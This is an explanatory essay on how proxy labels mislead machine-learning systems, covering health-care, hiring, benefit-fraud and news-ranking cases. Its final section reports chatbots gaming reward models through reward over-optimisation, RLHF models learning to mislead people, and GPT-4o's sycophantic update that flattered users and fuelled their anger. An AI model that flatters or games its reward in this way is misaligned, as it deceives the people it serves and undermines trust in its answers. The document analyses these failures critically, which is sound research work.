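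In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) got better results from ordinary training with later adjustment than from training on the real costs, even though training on the costs would seem to teach the model what matters to the people using it. They tested both methods on diagnosis from chest X-rays with deep neural networks and on recognition of objects in CIFAR, a standard collection of small images. In each test they gave one category 99 times the weight of the others, trained the model five times by each method and compared the averages. The table shows the improvement over training on the costs.

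| Category with extra weight | Reduction in cost-weighted loss | Improvement in final classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cats | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Adjustment after training gave a lower loss in every case than training the model to minimise that loss. In all but the infiltration test, the worst of the five adjusted models beat the best of the five trained to minimise it. The gains in final classifications were much smaller, because a better probability changes a yes-or-no decision only if it crosses the cutoff.

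Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two parts of training. A model has to learn to tell X-rays apart and then choose an answer given what it has learned. Heavy weights encourage the right choice but reduce the benefit of learning. If the true probability of pneumonia is 30 percent, the best answer under the weighted loss is 97.7 percent, and if the true probability is 60 percent, the best answer is 99.3 percent. A model that can't distinguish these two patients therefore adds little to its loss by giving both about the same answer. Training changes parameters according to how much each change reduces the loss, so it does less to improve this distinction.

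Weighted training could still help with some problems because, in the theory, it increases the reward for learning when probabilities are extreme. The experiments cover only two applications and leave out settings in which decisions affect later data. For the CIFAR images, Autor and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest categories, where there was most room for improvement. Adjusting afterwards does have a practical advantage, because the hospital can change its mind about how serious each kind of error is without retraining the model, but neither method corrects a bad label.

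### Predictions that change the data

Once the site starts using its model, the predictions affect the data it collects next. Researchers call this performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a cycle in which a model's predictions influence its environment and developers retrain the model on the resulting data. This influence is often intended, as when a hospital predicts an illness to prevent it.

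The school closure story shows how this cycle can hide mistakes. Suppose the site gives the lead to any story with a predicted click rate above 5 percent. If the model predicts 2 percent, the story runs lower down and gets 2 percent, but if it predicts 6 percent, the story leads and gets 6 percent. Either prediction would come true, so the site can't learn which was better by checking the resulting clicks. Retraining on those clicks would only confirm the prediction the model started with.

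Social scientists worried about such effects long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon proved, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, that some forecasts can influence events and still be right on average. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently no matter how the predictions affect the outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range. The forecasts can also be right on average within many groups of cases.

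But Perdomo also shows that these forecasts can be useless. As an extreme example, suppose a story succeeds only if it leads the page, and the site uses the predicted chance of success as the story's chance of getting the lead. If the model predicts 50 percent for every story, half of them will lead and succeed, so the prediction will be right on average. It is also "performatively stable", meaning no other model would do better on the data it produces. Yet it doesn't distinguish stories that will succeed from those that won't, and its average squared error of 0.25 is the worst possible in this example.

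The field's alternative standard is performative risk, a model's error on the data that result from its own use. Predictions of 0 percent and 100 percent both have a performative risk of zero here, because both always come true. Since the first would place every story low on the page and the second would give every story the lead position, low performative risk doesn't identify a good front page either. Perdomo notes that designers can instead choose a loss that rewards the outcomes they want, but the site would still have to decide what its front page is for.

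*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients it expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped most.

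The table uses made-up survival rates and assumes equal numbers of patients with each type of tumour.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survival, fast-growing | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Average survival | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 40% | 70% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Slow-growing only | 20% | 70% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Fast-growing only | 40% | 65% | 52.5% | 0.63 |

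The harmful policy makes the model look better, because the patients predicted to die sooner now die even sooner. Treating only fast-growing tumours would save more lives with the same number of treatments, but the model's AUC would fall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise in AUC can mean benefit or harm, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good. For instance, if a hospital starts giving an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, they have fewer heart attacks and the model's predictions get worse.

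They also prove that if a model's probabilities match the actual rates both before and after a hospital adopts it, the model hasn't changed any outcomes. Their proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Even this simple case shows that a hospital monitoring only accuracy could keep a harmful model or withdraw a useful one.

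### How readers and publishers respond

The next round of labels also depends on how people adapt to the ranking. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models one such feedback loop. Each reader has a view about some unknown fact, and each news item contains a claim about it. Readers are more likely to click on items near the top, and most prefer items that lean the same way they do. After clicking, they may like or share an item if it is close to their own view. The platform ranks items by their clicks plus η times their likes and shares, where η is a weight it chooses.

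In the long run, the share of clicks that goes to items making claim y is roughly proportional to

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common such items are, and μ(y) is how often readers would like or share them if the ranking had no effect. Most items are close to the truth, so those items get most of the clicks when η is zero. But in the model, people with more extreme views like and share more often. Raising η therefore moves extreme items up the page, where everyone is more likely to click on them. In simulations, increasing η from 0 to 100 raised the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, and widened the gap between the two sides' reading from 1.8 to 2.8.

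Total engagement rises with η too, so a platform that cares only about engagement will choose a high η. Germano and colleagues suggest a tax on each like or share to discourage this. However, the harm depends on their assumption that extreme readers are more likely to like and share. If moderate readers are just as likely to do so, a higher η brings what people read closer to the truth and narrows the gap. They defend the assumption with earlier research on Facebook, which found that posts at the political extremes made up a large part of the hard news that people shared, but found no such pattern for sport or entertainment. Their conclusion may therefore apply to hard news, such as the council's budget, but not to entertainment, such as the footballer's divorce.

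They then look for these effects in surveys from before and after January 2018, when Facebook gave much more weight to shares and reactions. In Italy, the proportion of people who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by 4.6 percentage points more among those who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who didn't. People's dislike of opposing parties relative to their own also rose more in the first group, by about 0.12 standard deviations. In the United States, the proportion who described themselves as very liberal or very conservative rose by about 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media.

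This is weak evidence for the loop. The surveys record people's stated politics but not what they saw, clicked on or shared. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, and Italy had an election during the period. Leaving out January to March 2018 made the estimates larger, but an election can affect opinions after the campaign ends. Experiments that changed people's feeds have mostly found little or no effect on dislike of the other party. Germano and colleagues reply that those experiments were short and changed the feed for only a small share of users, so they could miss effects that build up when a whole platform changes. That is possible, but their surveys can't confirm it.

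Gauthier and colleagues observed part of the loop more directly on X, where people kept following activist accounts that they had found through the algorithm. The algorithm changed even the chronological feed that people would see without it. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed they would have seen at the end of the experiment was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for those who hadn't. This comparison includes only participants who ran a browser extension at the end, which 599 people did across the whole experiment.

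The experiment also shows how a ranking can affect which labels a platform collects. News organisations supplied about 27 percent of posts in the chronological feeds and 11 percent in the algorithmic ones. A model trained on engagement with the algorithmic feed would have fewer examples of how people respond to news. The researchers didn't observe X retraining its algorithm, so this effect on training is an inference.

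Publishers can respond to a ranking by changing what they produce, as some YouTube creators did when they adjusted video lengths to suit watch time. Neither Perdomo's proof nor Germano and colleagues' model covers this response, because the proof assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not features, and the model keeps the supply of news items fixed. If the news site's ranking favours headlines that withhold the answer, its council reporter may replace "Council rejects its own budget, 14 votes to 9" with "What the council did next". The story could then move up the page without being any more newsworthy, and its clicks would become training data for the site's next model.

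## Detecting a wrong label: hospital care, hiring and benefit fraud

A held-out test can't reveal that clicks are the wrong label, because the correct answers in the test are clicks too. Finding the fault requires comparing the predictions with a second measure that is closer to newsworthiness. Hospitals can make this kind of comparison more easily than newspapers, because they keep medical records as well as bills.

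### Medical spending as a label for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want the patients who would benefit most, and they assume those are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

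The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The researchers had scores, bills and health records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients.

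They first compared spending at equal scores. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Spending at a given score was therefore roughly the same for both groups, and a developer who checked the algorithm for racial bias this way would have found almost none.

The researchers then made the same comparison with health, H, in place of spending. If the score R means the same thing for both groups,

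E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on what doctors choose to diagnose, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Earlier research suggests that the difference in diabetes alone corresponds to a 30 percent difference in mortality.

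This happened because Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. A more accurate prediction of spending would have reproduced this gap more closely.

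To estimate how many places in the programme the gap affected, the researchers simulated enrolment without it. They took the White patient just above the cutoff and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

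That figure comes from a simulation, not from a model trained on a better label. The simulation used the patients' recorded conditions, which no model could have known in advance, and it only replaced White patients with Black ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same features with different labels and tested them on patients they had kept out of the training data. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

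| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all avoidable spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label but fairly well on the others, so a developer could have justified choosing any of them. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last. The usual performance measures barely showed how much the choice of label mattered to the people competing for places.

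Doctors' judgment didn't make up for the label either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and chance could explain the gap between those two figures. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's features and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and spending. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

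The experiment was a calculation on existing data. The paper reports a plan to use the results in a later version of the product, but no improvement in any patient's care. It also measures success by counting chronic conditions, which were presumably part of the new label. This count is itself a proxy and, like diabetes diagnoses, misses illnesses in people who see doctors less often. Still, the experiment shows that a biased label can be much easier to fix than to notice, since the developers could leave the rest of the system unchanged.

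### Two explanations for Amazon's hiring tool

Employers rarely have an objective test of who is a good employee. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been working since 2014 on programs that rated applicants from one to five stars based on their CVs. By 2015 it was clear that the system treated men and women differently when rating them for technical jobs. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the models had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, adds that the tool marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's". According to Arab News's 2018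 version of the Reuters story, the results were almost random by the time Amazon shut the project down.

The usual explanation for a hiring model's bias against women is a biased label. Employers often treat past hiring decisions as a record of who was a good candidate. If managers favoured men, a model that predicts their decisions well will mark applicants down for any sign that they are women. St George's, a medical school in London, withdrew an admissions algorithm because it had similarly learned from past decisions to screen out women and ethnic minorities.

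Isley and colleagues, whose experiment with altered admissions scores appears earlier, offer another explanation that would apply even if every label were fair. For a model that adds up weighted features, the average difference between its predictions for the male and female versions of the same application is

bias = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₖαₖ

Here sⱼ is how much feature j changes, on average, when a woman's application becomes a man's, and αⱼ is the weight the model gives that feature. The feature for the word "women's" changes a great deal. Its weight should be zero if the word has nothing to do with the job, but it can be nonzero if the word correlates with something relevant that isn't among the model's inputs.

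Suppose experience with a certain programming tool makes people better at a job, but CVs rarely mention it. Suppose also that 60 percent of past male applicants had this experience, compared with 40 percent of past female applicants. A model trained on perfectly fair ratings of job performance would learn to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", because applicants with that word on their CVs had the experience less often. It would mark down these CVs even when the applicant had the experience.

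Isley and colleagues found a small effect of this sort in their admissions data before they added any bias. On a scale from 4 to 20, their models rated the same application 0.64 points higher when the applicant was listed as a woman rather than a man, with a margin of error of 0.56. The difference almost vanished when the models had more information, including how past students had performed. The researchers conclude that the admissions officers probably hadn't favoured women, and that the models had used gender as a substitute for missing information.

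Rewriting CVs can therefore show that a model penalises women, but not why, and the two possible causes need different repairs. If past decisions were unfair, the company needs a better label. If relevant facts were missing, it could keep the label and improve the features, perhaps with a rubric of the kind Isley and colleagues propose. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that extra features can do harm when the label is also biased. Isley and colleagues raise missing information only as a possibility in Amazon's case, and both explanations could be true. Most of the CVs came from men in an industry that employed few women, so past decisions very likely played a part.

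### When a label mixes fraud with mistakes

Fraud is hard to label because it depends on intent, which a claim form doesn't record. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, writes that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions labeled benefit claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy. That label covers both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes.

Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, of which 10 are fraudulent. Another 20 claims in the first group contain honest mistakes, compared with 70 in the second, where people have more complicated circumstances. In total, 3 percent of the first group's claims and 8 percent of the second's are inaccurate. A model that predicts inaccuracies perfectly would rate the second group as nearly three times as risky, even though fraud is equally common in both.

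DWP's own documents give less detail about the label. Its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, covers a model that scores requests for advances, which are repayable sums for people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The department describes the model's output as the probability that a request is fraudulent, and the label only as based on "historic Advances outcome data". It withholds most technical details because it says they could help criminals. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud detection and found that the department had fully answered seven. It describes DWP's models as flagging cases that may be fraudulent or in error, which is at least consistent with Coston's account.

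DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) analyses how the model treats different groups. Staff review the requests the model flags, and the assessment counts a flag as correct if an official then refuses to pay. The table shows some of the results for April 2024 to March 2025. A value of 2 means an outcome was twice as common as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | How often the model flagged a request | How often officials refused a flagged request |
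|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused their flagged requests only about half as often. DWP accepted that the model wasn't working as well as it expected for older claimants and decided to retrain it. It was satisfied with the results for couples because the model flagged them less often than single people and officials refused their flagged requests less often. That seems too generous, since the refusal rate for flagged couples was only about a quarter of the rate for flagged single people. If a score means the same thing for everyone, refusal rates among flagged requests should be broadly similar across groups,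 as they were for UK and non-UK nationals.

These comparisons can show that the model predicts refusals badly for some groups, but not whether a refusal is a good label for fraud. If officials are quicker to refuse honest applicants who have unfamiliar documents, for example, the model could learn to flag those people, and further refusals would make the flags look correct. DWP mixes some low-risk requests in with the flagged ones and doesn't tell staff which are which. This keeps the score from swaying officials and provides outcomes for requests that would otherwise go unchecked, but it doesn't correct the officials' own errors. Someone would have to investigate a sample of refusals thoroughly enough to separate fraud from mistakes.

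Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 had already found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, partly because a person makes every decision. Human review stops the model from refusing anyone by itself, but the example of the hospital's doctors shows how little review can change whom a model prioritises. DWP also points out that the model finds fraud about three times as often as a random check.

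Trendall (2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*) reports that over three years officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. As of April 2026, it had not published the results of the retraining. Retraining on the same outcomes could reduce the excess flags for older people, but it would not correct any fault in the label.

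### Checks on what a label measures

In the hospital study, outside researchers found the problem after the algorithm was in wide use. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that developers could anticipate many such problems with the methods social scientists use to evaluate measurements. Psychologists, for example, can't observe intelligence directly, so they infer it from test answers. They then assess the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to assess measures of risk, need and merit in the same way.

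They begin with reliability, which is whether a measure gives similar results when the thing measured hasn't changed. A statistical model of teaching effectiveness gave one New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A news site can't repeat a measurement on another day, because news gets old, but it could show the same page to two random halves of its visitors and compare their clicks. If it also reranked each half's page by recent clicks, different stories might come out on top, as different songs did in the MusicLab experiment.

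A measure can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity. The table applies them to clicks.

| Aspect | Question | Clicks as a measure of newsworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Some do, but a footballer's divorce outranks the council's budget |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything the quality involves, and nothing else? | Clicks also depend on a story's position and on what its headline withholds |
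| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same quality? | Journalists and readers choose noticeably different top stories |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid tracking other qualities more than it should? | Curiosity can raise clicks without making a story more newsworthy |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that didn't go into it? | The site could check whether much-clicked stories prompt official responses |
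| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded claims about the quality? | Clicks on election stories should rise as voting day approaches |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Reporters may start to write headlines that hide the news |

Content validity is the hardest kind to establish for newsworthiness. In Jacobs and Wallach's three-part account, developers should state which meaning of a disputed quality they have in mind, include only things related to that meaning, and combine them in the right way. A publisher would first have to decide whether newsworthiness means importance to the public or interest to subscribers. Clicks might measure interest fairly well but importance badly. Even if the publisher chose interest, a story with twice the clicks might not be twice as interesting.

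Checking content validity would have revealed a problem with medical spending as a label for illness before anyone trained a model. Spending also reflects access to care, and people with the same illness don't all have the same access. Checking predictive validity would have revealed a problem too, because patients with equal predicted costs didn't have equal health.

Jacobs and Wallach also count it as a failure of discriminant validity that only 18 percent of the patients selected for the programme were Black, since Black Americans have worse health on average. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Black patients made up about 12 percent of the hospital data, so the algorithm was already selecting them at a higher rate than White patients. Only the comparison of illness at equal scores showed that the rate was still too low.

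Convergent validity can be misleading. Clicks may agree closely with shares because provocative headlines raise both. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict reoffending, which would probably agree with one another because they all treat arrests as crimes. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measure has been validated and doesn't have the same fault.

None of these checks has a fixed passing score. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a strength, because validity is a matter of degree and has to be argued for, but without one, a team under pressure can convince itself that almost any label is valid.

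### A statistical test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston proposes a formal test for discriminant validity, one of the seven aspects. The test compares how well a model predicts things it should predict with how well it predicts something it shouldn't, and it doesn't require a record of the target.

The analyst first chooses yes-or-no outcomes of two kinds. Permissible proxies are reasonable stand-ins for the target, and impermissible proxies are things the model should not be predicting in place of the target. Coston's main example is a model that predicts success at law school from applicants' undergraduate grades and admissions test scores. The permissible proxies are first-year grades, final grades and whether the student passed the bar exam, and the impermissible ones are gender and race. Because race may be related to success for historical reasons, the model may predict race to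 some extent, but not as well as it predicts success.

The next step is calibration, which converts the model's score f into a probability for each outcome separately:

P(outcome = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

Each outcome has its own A and B, which come from applicants set aside for this purpose. One applicant's score might translate into a 60 percent chance of good grades and a 55 percent chance of being a man. The aim is to compare how well the score predicts each outcome, though the developers built it to predict only one.

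The analyst then computes the loss on each outcome for every applicant in a third dataset. If there is only one permissible proxy, the analyst uses a standard test of paired differences (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) to check whether the loss on the impermissible proxy tends to be higher. If there are several, the analyst ranks each applicant's losses from lowest to highest and averages the rank of the impermissible proxy. With three permissible proxies and one impermissible proxy, that average would be 2.5 if the outcomes were interchangeable. To check whether a higher average could be due to chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles each applicant's four losses among the outcomes and counts how often the impermissible proxy's average rank is at least as high as in the real data.

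If that happens rarely enough, the verdict is "discriminant", meaning there is good evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcomes better. Otherwise the verdict is "indiscriminant", meaning the model may be predicting the wrong thing or there may be too little data to tell. Coston recommends collecting more data first. If the verdict persists, the developers should reconsider the label and the whole task instead of adjusting the model until it passes. The test also uses a stricter standard when an analyst tries several models or impermissible proxies, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

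The law school model passed the test for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 percent of applicants and the best predicted for only 2.4 percent. It failed for race, which was the best predicted outcome for 91 percent of applicants. Coston then tried a model trained to hide race from an "adversary" (a second model trained to recover it), but it also failed for race.

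The result for race is less clear than it appears, because 93 percent of the applicants in the data were white. If the model's score were a random number, calibration would give every applicant a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median first-year grades. The average log loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so the score would seem to predict race much better than grades, even though it contained no information about either. Coston intends calibration to remove the effect of such differences in frequency, but an outcome shared by most applicants is still easier to predict after calibration than one that is evenly split.

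An appendix to the paper points to the same problem. When Coston used high family income as the impermissible proxy, the model again failed, even though it could barely tell high-income applicants from the rest, with an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.65 for final grades. Only about 8 percent of applicants had a high income, and the loss was lower for income than for grades in 92 percent of cases, which is about what one would expect if the model predicted that nobody had a high income.

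The original model still gives good grounds for concern about race. Its AUC was 0.89 for race, far above its 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The case against the model trained to hide race is weaker. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, down from 0.39, and were more closely related to grades and bar results. A fairer test might compare how much the score reduces each loss relative to a constant guess. The news site would need a similar comparison to tell whether its click model was mainly predicting which stories involve celebrities, since most stories don't.

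Coston's second example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The permissible proxy was rearrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS failed the test for age, though under-25s are a minority of defendants, so the difference in frequency may also have contributed to that result. It narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against the 0.025 required after correcting for testing two proxies. An appendix that reports the race comparison on its own counts it as a pass. Coston treats the result as borderline, and it would be unwise to base a decision about COMPAS on either version.

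Even a clear pass would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime well. Arrests depend on policing as well as crime, so a tool might predict rearrest much better than it predicts race and still be a poor guide to crime. The data also have a selective labels problem because they leave out defendants who stayed in jail. The test assumes that the permissible proxies are valid, so a front-page model could pass by predicting shares better than it predicts celebrity stories, and still rank stories at the top because they provoke anger.

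## User ratings as labels for chatbots

Suppose the news site adds a chatbot that answers readers' questions about local affairs. The site wants accurate, useful answers. Its logs don't record which answers meet that standard, but they can record which ones people liked. Chatbot developers therefore often use approval as a proxy label. They train one model to predict people's ratings, then train the chatbot to write answers that this model scores highly.

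### From ratings to rewards

The model that predicts ratings is a reward model. To train one, developers typically show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will pick A. The log loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. If the labels are thumbs or hearts, the reward model predicts the chance of a positive reaction, much as a click model predicts the chance of a click.

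Next comes reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because reward models make mistakes, developers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the task as

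maximise E[r̂(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K

Here r̂ is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, and π₀ and π are the chatbot before and after training. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers, and K is the limit on this divergence.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things a high score might reflect: whether the answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what the reward model predicts about that approval. An answer can therefore score too highly because the reward model overestimates how much people would approve of it, or because people approve of an incorrect answer.

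### Searching for the reward model's errors

The site's front-page model can only rank the sixty stories that reporters wrote that day. A chatbot, by contrast, writes the items that the reward model scores, so training can search a vast range of possible answers for ones that the reward model overrates. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that when Meta trained a chatbot partly on users' heart reactions, putting too much weight on that signal led the chatbot to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

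The simplest kind of search is best-of-N, in which developers generate N answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. By the usual formula, this uses up a divergence of

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of 60 answers gives a K of 3.1, and choosing the best of 8,192 gives 8.0. Reinforcement learning instead changes the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers.

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known early measurements of how this affects quality. Because human raters were too expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead and trained other reward models on its choices. As K increased, the gold score rose roughly in proportion to √K, then levelled off or fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, a form of Goodhart's law.

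Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the result depends on the number of comparisons, M. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average improvement over the original chatbot is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number grows. With p equal to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37 percent. It also follows that K should grow no faster than the logarithm of M, because further optimisation can't add to the ceiling and may exploit errors.

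Their experiments used a large gold model and three sizes of smaller reward model. For each amount of data M, they found the highest gold score at any N up to 8,192. With error-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in that score, while a straight line in M explained only about half. A curve in log M fitted nearly as well, so the sharply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

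These experiments probably understate the problem with real ratings, because their labels had no systematic bias. The same gold model supplied the labels and set the standard for a good answer.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. In direct preference optimisation, developers train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality declines in a similar way when the chatbot moves too far from its starting point.

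*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen versions of the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which have millions of users and which the developers trained to be engaging. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, whereas successful versions had usually achieved 50 to 65 percent. But a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7 percent of the time, and in an A/B test engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The developers now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign.

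Chatbots can also pick up bad habits from sources other than the reward model. The same team removed all emojis from answers before scoring, so that the reward model couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

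On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

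OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its existing signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that the ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

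A modest extra reward for thumbs-ups can make training favour flattery. In a made-up example, someone asks the chatbot about a weak letter they have written to the editor. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and has a 50 percent chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and has an 80 percent chance. The candid answer scores higher on the main reward alone. If the developers add half the chance of a thumbs-up to the reward, the candid answer totals 1.05 and the flattering one 1.10.

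OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had combined to cause the problem.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people reward flattery when they rate answers for training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

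Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning than OpenAI's own account does. Four employees said that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it validated people and prolonged conversations too readily, and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though the team's discussion may have taken place outside the formal tests.

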